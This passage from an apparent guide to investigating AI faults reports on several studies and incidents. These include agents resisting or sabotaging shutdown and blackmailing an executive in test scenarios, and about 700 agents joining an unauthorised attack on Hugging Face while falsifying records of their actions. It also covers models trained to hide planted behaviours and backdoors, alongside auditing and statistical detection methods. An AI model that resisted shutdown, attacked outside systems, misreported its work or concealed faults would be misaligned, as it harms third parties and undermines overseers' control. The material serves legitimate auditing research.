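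Readers of the DeepMind study also disputed what confusion would prove. One argued that an agent that resists shutdown to finish its work is already following the worrying logic, since nearly any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that logic for now but doesn't remove it. A member of the team replied that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because people can change the prompt. The experiment supports the team's narrower claim that this test gives little evidence of a drive to survive for its own sake. The reruns don't show whether goals from prompts will stay easy to override in more capable agents.

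Results from one setup may not carry over to another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown of another model it had worked well with.

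An agent's stated reason for an action is also a hypothesis to test. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where an AI agent can blackmail an executive who plans to replace it. The models' reasoning often contained sentences about self-preservation. The researchers went back to the point just before such a sentence, had the model continue from there many times, and looked at the runs in which the idea never came back. The rates of blackmail and other outcomes barely changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

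This suggests that the sentences about survival were mostly justifications for a choice the models would have made anyway. It doesn't rule out an influence that the models never wrote down. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model hints about the answers to exam questions, and the hints gradually shifted its reasoning even when it never mentioned them.

### When nobody can rerun the agent

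In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR tried to establish why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

METR had language models tag the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags. The models tagged 97 agents as interested in the program that scored the agents' work, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR had no time to check the tags carefully, and the first two motives were often hard to tell apart.

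The agents' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their written statements. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that other agents could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do that.

Confusion about what was allowed does not explain the attack well. The instructions specified how the agents should solve their tasks, and in the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR scanned for this question, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and none concluded that it was permitted. Confusion about whom to obey is harder to rule out, because the agents also received requests from one another and may have treated those requests as instructions.

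Reruns in a sealed environment could test these possibilities. Many of the original tasks were impossible, so one version could use only solvable tasks. Another could remove the messages from other agents, and a third could include an instruction that other companies' systems were off limits. METR couldn't try any of this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

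At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries about the agents' actions, although all the cases METR found were small tests. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did most of the reading. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which may have made its summaries too charitable.

Reruns would show which conditions bring out the behaviour but not how the model acquired it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for broader investigations, which would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

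## Searching for faults nobody has named

The tests described so far check a proposed explanation, and sometimes nobody has one. Suppose the shop has raised the lookup quota, restored the courier's status and removed the line about brevity, but the staff still feel that something is off and can't give an example when the team asks. The team can wait for a clearer complaint, or it can search widely for odd behaviour and hope to find something specific enough to test.

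### How an automated auditor works

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model, the target, often in hundreds of conversations. At the shop it might work like this:

1. A person gives it a starting instruction, such as to look for customers whom the chatbot treats differently for no good reason.
2. The auditor proposes something to check. Perhaps customers who make spelling mistakes get shorter replies.
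3. It writes pairs of messages that differ only in spelling, sends them to a copy of the chatbot and compares the replies.
4. It refines the idea or drops it and proposes another.
5. It reports what it found, with the conversations as evidence.

Insights Generator reads existing logs, whereas an auditor invents customers and can create situations that few real customers have met. The auditor's findings therefore show what the chatbot can do but give little evidence of how often it does it.

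Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such systems from 2025. The first investigates one model in depth, using chat, a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In one run, output from an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. The second agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

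Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a researcher and an automated auditor examine five models, three of which the team had trained to misbehave. The auditor's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The researcher classified all five models correctly after reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts. The auditor had scored individual transcripts well but lost the evidence when it combined about 2,100 of them per model. An investigator with only an hour should therefore read the most suspicious transcripts rather than the summary.

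### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Most of a language model's habits have nothing to do with a recent complaint. If the chatbot seemed fine until the provider changed the model, the team can narrow the search to the differences between the old and new versions. Researchers call this model diffing, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to the tool that shows programmers which lines of a file have changed.

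One way is to compare the models' internal representations. Researchers had mostly used this method to compare a model with a fine-tuned copy of it (a copy with some extra training). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended it to models with different designs, which matters because new releases often have a new design. But the shop can't use this method because it has no access to the internals of its provider's models.

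Reading the answers can work about as well as examining a model's internal features. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved method based on a language model performed comparably to one that used internal features, and usually described the differences more abstractly. The shop could replay 500 of February's questions on both versions and ask a language model to describe how the two sets of answers differ.

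The agent in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* questions the models for up to ten turns and must report finding no difference if its hypotheses fail. This matters because a language model required to name a difference will name one even if none exists. As with a replay, an easy control is to compare a model with itself, since any difference the agent reports is then false.

Someone who has both sets of weights can start without asking the models anything. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in each layer:

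ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits ΔW into separate directions and ranks them by size. The largest directions tend to correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. The method then measures how closely the model's activity lines up with each direction, and flags any input for which this measurement falls outside the range seen so far. In tests on models with backdoors (secret phrases that switch off the safety rules), it flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing the phrase and less than 1% of normal inputs.

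Watching many directions at once makes false alarms more likely, especially before the system has seen much traffic. If nothing unusual is going on, the newest of n inputs has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest so far in a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Watching 40 directions in each of a model's 32 layers makes t 1,280, so this limit falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs.

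Comparing two versions also can't reveal a fault they share. OpenAI's March 2025 release of ChatGPT was already too sycophantic, so comparing the April update with it would have shown only the increase in sycophancy.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

To find out whether a search works, researchers need a model with a fault they already know about. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model exploited systematic biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and hid that it did so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

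This was encouraging, but four attempts is a small sample, and nobody can take part twice because they now know the answer. Software can repeat the task without remembering earlier attempts. Anthropic's investigator agent found the objective in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions, and it tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so these rates may be too high.

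Repeating a weak search helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, five runs have a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁵). The team would then have five reports, most of them wrong, and would need a way to tell which to believe.

### What helped in AuditBench

Testing on a single target can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 targets made from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, deferring to users who are wrong, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

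The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training had the models imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

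The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and had one extra tool in most set-ups. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
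| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply and the target writes the rest. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

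The helper mattered because the investigator used the tools badly on its own. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With a helper, the investigator exposed the models that flattered Anthropic's staff through user sampling, in which the target writes a user's message. The targets invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how they treated people from different companies. It found the flattery in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the milder concealment training.

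Honesty steering changes a model's internal activity to make it more truthful. It hindered the investigation because the steered targets often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

Even a good clue may not lead an investigator to the fault. In one case, a model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool that reads the model's internal features pointed to programming contests, which was close, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

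The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all set-ups, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. In that harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The ranking in the table therefore mostly reflects results on the easier targets.

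### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural faults

Planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones in some ways. Sheshadri and colleagues point to research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. An investigator looking for a planted behaviour also knows that it exists, while the shop's team may be searching a chatbot that has no fault.

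They are harder in other ways. Developers don't train customer service chatbots to hide their mistakes, and GPT-4o's users noticed its flattery immediately after the April 2025 update.

A more serious difference for this kind of work is that every fault in AuditBench is in the model's weights, while Claude Code's bug in idle sessions was in the software around the model. An auditor that opened a new conversation for every question would never have triggered that bug. An auditor that called the model directly would also have bypassed Claude Code's system prompt and its length limit. The shop should run its auditor on a full copy of the chatbot, with the prompt, tools and memory that customers get, and include long and interrupted sessions.

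There is some evidence that these methods can find behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent brought up several that the company then described in its report on Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". Zhong and Raghunathan's comparison of weights pointed to undocumented training priorities in popular open models, such as emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed some of these in OLMo, a model whose training data are public. But no one has a complete list of a real model's faults, so no one can calculate the share that a search misses. AuditBench's 58% is useful for choosing a tool, but it doesn't mean that the shop has a 58% chance of finding its fault.

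### Why broad searches produce false findings

An attempt could succeed in AuditBench even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Wrong guesses do little harm in a contest, but the shop would have to investigate all ten guesses.

Wrong findings are also common when searching logs. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's replies fail, whatever the kind of customer, and a program checks 200 slices of 40 chats each. The chance of nine or more failures in one slice is about 1.5%, so the program should find about three slices with failure rates of at least 22.5%. Each would look like a fault that more than doubles the failure rate, and a language model could easily write a convincing explanation.

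The usual measure of this problem is the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of a search's reported findings that are false. "Expected" means averaged over many repetitions of the search, and a repetition that reports nothing counts as a share of zero.

An ordinary significance test doesn't control the share of findings that are wrong. Suppose an auditor proposes 100 patterns, of which 5 are real, and the team tests each with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real pattern. On average, the team confirms 4 real patterns and 4.75 false ones, so more than half of the findings are wrong.

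Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured the false discovery rate of five methods that use language models as auditors to find patterns in another model's behaviour. The auditors had to work out, for instance, which dishes a model writes longer recipes for in French than in English, or when an image generator draws too many right-handed people. None of the five methods included a statistical test, so the auditor reported whatever it judged to be a pattern.

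Their false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95. On the text tasks, the best method was an agent that kept a research log, at 27%, and the worst was asking the target about its own habits, at 93%.

Nobody has a list of the true patterns, so the researchers estimated these rates by retesting each finding with 100 new requests. If a pattern is false, its p-value in the retest is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of the false patterns therefore have a p-value above 0.5, and real patterns rarely do, so doubling the share of findings above 0.5 gives an estimate of the share that is false. If three findings out of ten have a p-value above 0.5, about six of the ten are probably false. The estimate is rough for a single search and more reliable when averaged over many searches.

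### E-values and the selection rule

Madras and colleagues reduce false findings with an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the pattern is false. It is like the balance of someone who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real, at odds that are fair if it isn't. An e-value of 40 means the $1 has become $40. If the pattern is false, the chance of reaching $40 or more is at most 1 in 40, because a higher chance would push the average balance above $1.

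The likelihood ratios used earlier to compare two explanations of the shop's vague replies are also e-values. The ratio of 2,076 in favour of the courier explanation is an e-value against the brevity explanation.

The team can also convert a p-value into an e-value. One formula is E = κ × p^(κ − 1), where the team chooses κ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 gives 50.

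E-values are convenient in a search because the team can multiply them. If a first batch of requests gives 5 and a fresh batch gives 4, the combined e-value is 20. Multiplying p-values overstates the evidence. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but if the pattern isn't real, the chance of a product of 0.04 or less is about 17%.

To decide which findings to report, the team uses a rule known as eBH:

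1. Choose a target α for the false discovery rate, and a number K that is at least as large as the number of hypotheses the search will test.
2. Rank the e-values from largest to smallest.
3. Multiply each e-value by its rank.
4. Find the lowest-ranked e-value for which the product is at least K/α. Report that hypothesis and all those above it.

Suppose the target is 0.1 and the search produces e-values of 120, 40, 18, 3 and 0.5.

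| Rank | E-value | Rank × e-value | At least 50 (K = 5)? | At least 200 (K = 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | No | No |

From the same evidence, the team reports three findings if it allowed for five hypotheses and none if it allowed for twenty.

The rule keeps the expected share of false findings at or below α. If the team reports k findings, each has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α × E/K. Each false finding adds 1/k to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There are at most K of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof holds even if the hypotheses are not independent, which is helpful because patterns in a chatbot's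 behaviour often overlap.

Madras and colleagues added this rule to the five methods. Each method used half of its requests to find patterns and the other half to test them. The false discovery rate fell to around the target of 0.1 on average, although it reached 0.29 for one method on the right-handedness task. The researchers suspect that some hypotheses for that task were too vague to test properly.

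This also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of requests, probably in part because it halved the requests available for the search. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false finding causes. The shop may prefer a longer list with more mistakes if checking a finding takes ten minutes, but it should prefer the shorter list if each finding leads to a change in the system prompt.

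### Letting the search decide how many hypotheses to test

Choosing K in advance is awkward because a team that allows for too many hypotheses needs stronger evidence for each, while allowing for too few forces it to stop early. Counting the hypotheses afterwards instead breaks the proof if the count depends on the results.

Suppose every pattern in a search is false. The first bet pays $10 with a probability of 1 in 10, the second pays $20 with a probability of 1 in 20, the third pays $30 with a probability of 1 in 30, and so on. Each bet is fair. The searcher stops at the first win and sets K to the number of bets so far, which makes any win just large enough to report. The chance of a false finding within ten bets is then about 26%, although the target was 10%.

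DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, avoids this by limiting what the searcher can see. It repeats four steps:

1. The searcher chooses a hypothesis, either a new one or one that needs more evidence.
2. A separate agent sends a batch of requests to the target.
3. A statistical test turns the answers into an e-value, and DISCO multiplies it into the running e-value for that hypothesis.
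4. DISCO closes the hypothesis to further tests once its e-value reaches a ceiling, which was 50 in the experiments, or after three batches.

In the main version, the searcher sees only which broad band each e-value is in, such as "promising enough to continue", and not the exact e-value or the target's answers. The results can therefore affect the number of hypotheses only through these bands. The researchers can calculate how large a false hypothesis's e-value tends to be within each band and adjust the target error rate to compensate. They also allow for the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, which averaged about 3% per search. DISCO then applies the selection rule with K set to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

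The table compares it with two alternatives that also use e-values. In all three, the estimated false discovery rate averaged about 1% or less.

| Method | True discoveries per search, text tasks | True discoveries per search, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Report every e-value above 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The last method is much simpler than DISCO and did about as well, but it has no guarantee. It exceeded the target rate in a simulation where real patterns were rare. The shop's case may well be closer to that simulation, because a chatbot that mostly works has few faults to find.

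DISCO's guarantee also assumes that each answer depends only on the current request. A fixed model satisfies this, but a live system may not. For example, thousands of parcel questions from the shop's auditor can use up the quota for order lookups and make later replies vague. The provider could also replace the model halfway through the audit, and an e-value built from both halves would not describe either version.

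The shop can avoid most of this by searching a frozen copy of the chatbot, with a fixed model version and prompt, recorded lookup results and a new test account for each conversation. If something changes anyway, the team should reset the e-values to 1. A frozen copy, like a replay, does not reproduce live load.

### Testing on data the search hasn't seen

A team that doesn't want to use e-values can still apply the most important safeguard, which is to find patterns in one part of the data and test them on another. For a week of the shop's chats, it could work like this:

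1. Divide the customers, not the chats, into two halves at random, so that nobody appears in both.
2. Let people and language models search the first half as freely as they like.
3. Choose a few patterns, say six, and write each down as a hypothesis with a slice and a result that would refute it.
4. Test each of the six once on the second half.

With six tests, the team can keep the chance of even one false finding below 5% by requiring a p-value under 0.05/6, or about 0.008. This threshold is the same whether the search considered thirty patterns or three thousand, because the team chose the six without using the second half.

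In the earlier example, three slices each had at least nine failures in 40 replies by chance. In the second half, each should have about four failures in 40, like any other slice. A slice with a real failure rate of 25% should have about ten, which gives a p-value of 0.005, low enough to pass.

But a real fault of that size would reach ten failures only about 56% of the time, so a pattern that fails the test is unconfirmed. If it would be serious, the team should test it again on next week's chats. For patterns that pass, the second half also gives a fairer estimate of their size. Estimates from the first half tend to be too high because the search picked whatever looked most extreme there.

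The team can use the second half of the chats for testing only once. If a pattern fails there and the team narrows it to customers on mobile phones, then retests it on the same chats, the team is searching again and needs new data for the test. A busy chatbot produces new data every week, but the fault may be gone by then.

Splitting the data protects against patterns that arise by chance, but not against an error that affects both halves, such as a scanner that makes more mistakes in one language than another. Before acting on a pattern that appears in both halves, someone should judge a few dozen of the replies without knowing which ones the scanner flagged.

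## Investigating without access to the inside

The shop can freeze a copy of its chatbot, but the model runs on the provider's servers, which the shop can't inspect. Customers, researchers and journalists who suspect a fault in someone else's system have even less access. They can study their own logs, send the system the same questions repeatedly, read what the company publishes, and pool their reports.

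| Material | What it can establish about a change | What it can establish about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Own logs | When behaviour changed on one user's work | Little, unless the logs record the setting that changed |
| Repeated queries | Whether the same input now gets different output | That the user's own work isn't responsible, but not which part of the system is |
| Public documents | That the company announced a change, and when | Candidates to test, though a missing entry rules nothing out |
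| Pooled reports | Which kinds of user notice a problem | Which settings and habits to compare next |

Logs are most useful when they contain the disputed setting itself. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's account of the Claude Code complaints, describes how Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests from January to April 2026 to find out how long Anthropic's servers kept each processed conversation in their cache. He found a change and dated it to within about two days. From 1 February to 5 March, every cached token lasted one hour. From 8 March, 83–93% of what the servers cached lasted only five minutes.

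It was harder to say whether the change hurt anyone. Storing a conversation for an hour costs twice the normal input price, storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times, and reading it back costs 0.1 times. Suppose a share r of conversations resume once, between five minutes and an hour later, and the rest never resume. The one-hour cache then costs 2 + 0.1r per conversation, and the five-minute cache costs 1.25 + 1.25r because the servers have to store resumed conversations again. The five-minute cache is cheaper when r is below 0.75 / 1.15, or about 65%. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic argued that the change saved money overall because many requests are never followed up. According to Agent Hypervisor, that is probably right for customers who pay per token and wrong for subscribers, who reach their usage limits sooner.

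Public documents and journalists can put a company's position on record. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the changelog had listed the lower effort default. Anyone can check that claim, although the entry was incomplete, as described earlier.

Pooled reports can suggest who is affected. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to find out what had changed. In one forum thread, Hacker News' *Issue*, several people who split their work into small steps reported no trouble, so investigators could compare short supervised tasks with long unsupervised ones. Others blamed a larger context window, and one said that turning it off had restored the old quality. These were informal trials by people who knew which setting they were using. Another user counted 2.1 times as many expletives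 per message in his latest week as in the three weeks before, and concluded that either the model had degraded or he had become less patient.

### Comparing today's answers with last month's

Repeated queries remove the user's changing work and mood from the comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the idea into a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers:

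1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long. For a model with published weights, these reference answers can come from a copy the tester runs. For a closed model, they come from the same interface on an earlier date.
2. Later, collect ten new answers to each prompt with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. "Your parcel is late" and "Your parcel has arrived" match in two positions out of four.
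4. Average the matches among old answers, among new answers, and between old and new. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

Suppose that, on average, old answers match each other in 30% of positions, new answers match each other in 32%, and old answers match new ones in 25%. The result is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. If the model hasn't changed, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.12, the p-value is about 1.2%.

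In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% across changes that included watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

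Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have.

### Cheaper tests that read a single token

That test uses 25 × 10 × 50 = 12,500 output tokens for each sample. Two later methods need only one token per request.

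Log-probability tracking, a method from December 2025, works with interfaces that return the logarithm of each likely token's probability. The tester sends the same short prompt several times, asks for one token each time, and compares the average log-probabilities with earlier ones. This is more sensitive than comparing text because log-probabilities show how likely an answer was, while the text shows only one random draw.

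Suppose an update lowers the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" from 60% to 59%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, someone who saw only the answers would need about 38,000 before the update and 38,000 after it. The log-probability moves from −0.511 to −0.528, a difference of 0.017. If rounding on the servers makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the tester needs about

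15.7 × 0.01² / 0.0168² ≈ 6

requests on each side. But many interfaces don't return log-probabilities.

A method from February 2026 needs only the text. It tracks prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two first tokens. A model gives each token a score, and if two tokens are well ahead of the rest and differ in score by g, the probability of choosing the higher one is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

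where T is the temperature. At an exact tie, g is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. Now suppose an update shifts the gap to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only from 50% to 51.2%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and about a dozen requests before and after are enough to notice. A prompt with a clear favourite would be no use at that temperature, because the model would give the same token both times.

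The tester finds near-ties by sending many short prompts a few times each at a very low temperature and keeping the prompts that get two different first tokens. The method suits models that answer directly. If a model reasons before it answers, its first visible token depends on the many tokens sampled before it, so the simple calculation no longer applies.

### Why a detected change may not be a decline

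All three tests detect changes in the output, but they don't show whether it got worse. A safety fix, a better model or a new date in the system prompt can trigger them. Near-ties are so sensitive that a move to different hardware might change the output. To find out whether the answers got worse, the shop still needs a blind comparison of old and new replies.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will go off about 18 times a year even if nothing has changed, so the shop should repeat a positive test on new answers before it complains to anyone.

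A negative result is also limited, because a test with 77% power misses nearly a quarter of such changes, and any test covers only the prompts and route the tester used. Anthropic says its API was unaffected by the Claude Code faults in spring 2026, so a daily test through the API could have passed throughout. A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that an independent tracker of Claude Code itself showed no problem. If that tracker began each task in a new session, it would have missed the idle-session bug.

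### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a GitHub issue with the most detailed public evidence that Claude Code had got worse. She and Ben Vanik had been using the tool to write compilers and graphics drivers.

Accounts differ on who did the analysis. VibecodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* credits Laurenzo, while Agent Hypervisor credits Vanik. The analysis is also on Vanik's GitHub page, where benvanik (2026) explains in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude produced it from "my extensive data". On Hacker News, a user named noxa who linked to Vanik's script also claimed to be the author. It therefore seems that Vanik supplied the data, Claude wrote the text, and Laurenzo made the complaint.

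The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Its main measure, the number of files Claude read per edit, fell from 6.6 in the period labelled "good" to 2.0 in March. This is a reasonable warning sign, because an agent that edits code without reading the surrounding code is more likely to break something.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Share of all edits | Total edits implied |
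|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 72 | 6.2% | 1,160 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 3,476 | 24.2% | 14,400 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 5,028 | 33.7% | 14,900 |

The analysis concluded that Anthropic had caused the decline by reducing the model's reasoning. According to the analysis, the drop in quality "correlates precisely" with the `redact-thinking` header, which hid the reasoning. On Hacker News, noxa went further and accused Anthropic of rationing reasoning based on load and hiding it so nobody would notice.

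### Was February a fair baseline?

The good period contained about 1,160 edits, against 14,900 in a similar stretch of March. That would be enough to measure a ratio if the edits were independent, but edits in the same session resemble each other, and only one to three sessions ran at a time in February. Claude had also deleted the January logs, which held much of Vanik's earlier work.

The baseline wasn't stable either. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 5.2 in the week of 9 February, a drop of three quarters before the supposed decline began. With only that last week as the baseline, the fall to 2.0 would have been 62% instead of 70%.

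Meanwhile, Vanik's agents went from working on two parts of one software project in February to working across ten projects in early March, when he scaled up to between five and more than ten sessions at once. A quarter of March's requests went to a project called Bureau. If unfamiliar code takes 12 reads per edit and familiar code takes 1.5, the average is 6.6 when 49% of edits are to unfamiliar code and 2.0 when 5% are. Such a large shift seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the analysis doesn't report reads per edit for each project, so readers can't rule it out.

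A commenter on Hacker News suggested instead that dozens of agents adding 100,000 lines in a weekend had left a codebase too messy for any model to work on. Vanik could test this by restoring the February code from version control and repeating the same tasks with both an old and a new version of Claude Code. If the results were worse than in February, neither the messier code nor the change of projects could explain the drop. A normal result wouldn't prove that Anthropic's servers had been fine in March, because the test would run on the current ones.

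The rise in interruptions is harder to explain by the scale-up. Vanik stopped the model 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period and 5.9 times in March. Someone watching ten sessions has less attention for each, so we might expect fewer interruptions per call if the model had not declined. But he may also have become quicker to interrupt once he expected mistakes.

### Counts that looked stronger than they were

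The most widely repeated number came from a script that detected phrases such as "should I continue?" and made Claude keep working. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. Vanik wrote it in response to the problem and added each phrase after a particular incident. The same analysis records six occasions before 8 March when he corrected Claude for avoiding responsibility, so the behaviour wasn't new.

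Running the script on February's saved sessions would help, although phrases collected from March's failures would still be more likely to match March's sessions. Phrases collected from someone else's sessions would make a fairer list. The totals also need checking, since the published categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

The cost estimate has a more serious problem. According to the analysis, Vanik typed about as many prompts in March as in February, but API requests rose 80-fold and the estimated cost went from $345 to $42,121. The February figures are 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so February's request count is almost certainly incomplete and can't be used to calculate the increase. The analysis includes a warning about missing data for January but not for February.

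Percentages made some small numbers look dramatic. Use of the word "simplest" in Vanik's prompts rose by 642%, from about 4 uses in 319,000 words to 19 in 204,000. Agent Hypervisor then repeated the percentage as a change in Claude's own writing.

### Did hiding the reasoning reduce it?

The header reached 1.5% of reasoning blocks on 5 March and all of them by 12 March. If it had cut the model's reasoning, the amount of reasoning should have fallen that week. Instead, the median estimated in the analysis rose from 560 characters per block on 1–5 March to 600 after 12 March. This is consistent with Boris Cherny's reply, posted as bcherny, that the header changed only the display.

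After the header arrived, the analysis had to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a signature that Claude Code still saved with each block. Where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. This makes sense because, as McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning and the readable text is only a summary. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it assumes that the relation between the two lengths stayed the same after the header arrived.

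The evidence from before the header is better. The estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, from about 2,200 characters to 720, while the text was still visible. Cherny didn't dispute this. He named two changes that would have affected reasoning: adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, and the lower effort default in early March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February drop.

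But noxa said he had turned adaptive thinking off and set effort to the maximum, though he didn't say when. If he changed the settings after noticing the problem, adaptive thinking could still explain the early decline. If he had used them all along, neither of Cherny's changes would explain it. A record of the settings for each session would show which was the case.

The claim that Anthropic rationed reasoning by load rests on differences in reasoning length between hours of the day. The longest hourly median was 2.6 times the shortest before 8 March and 8.8 times afterwards. The later figure depends on 1 a.m., which had only 13 reasoning blocks, while busy hours had more than 1,000. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6. The data don't rule out rationing, but they are weak evidence for it.

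### What Anthropic confirmed, and what remains unexplained

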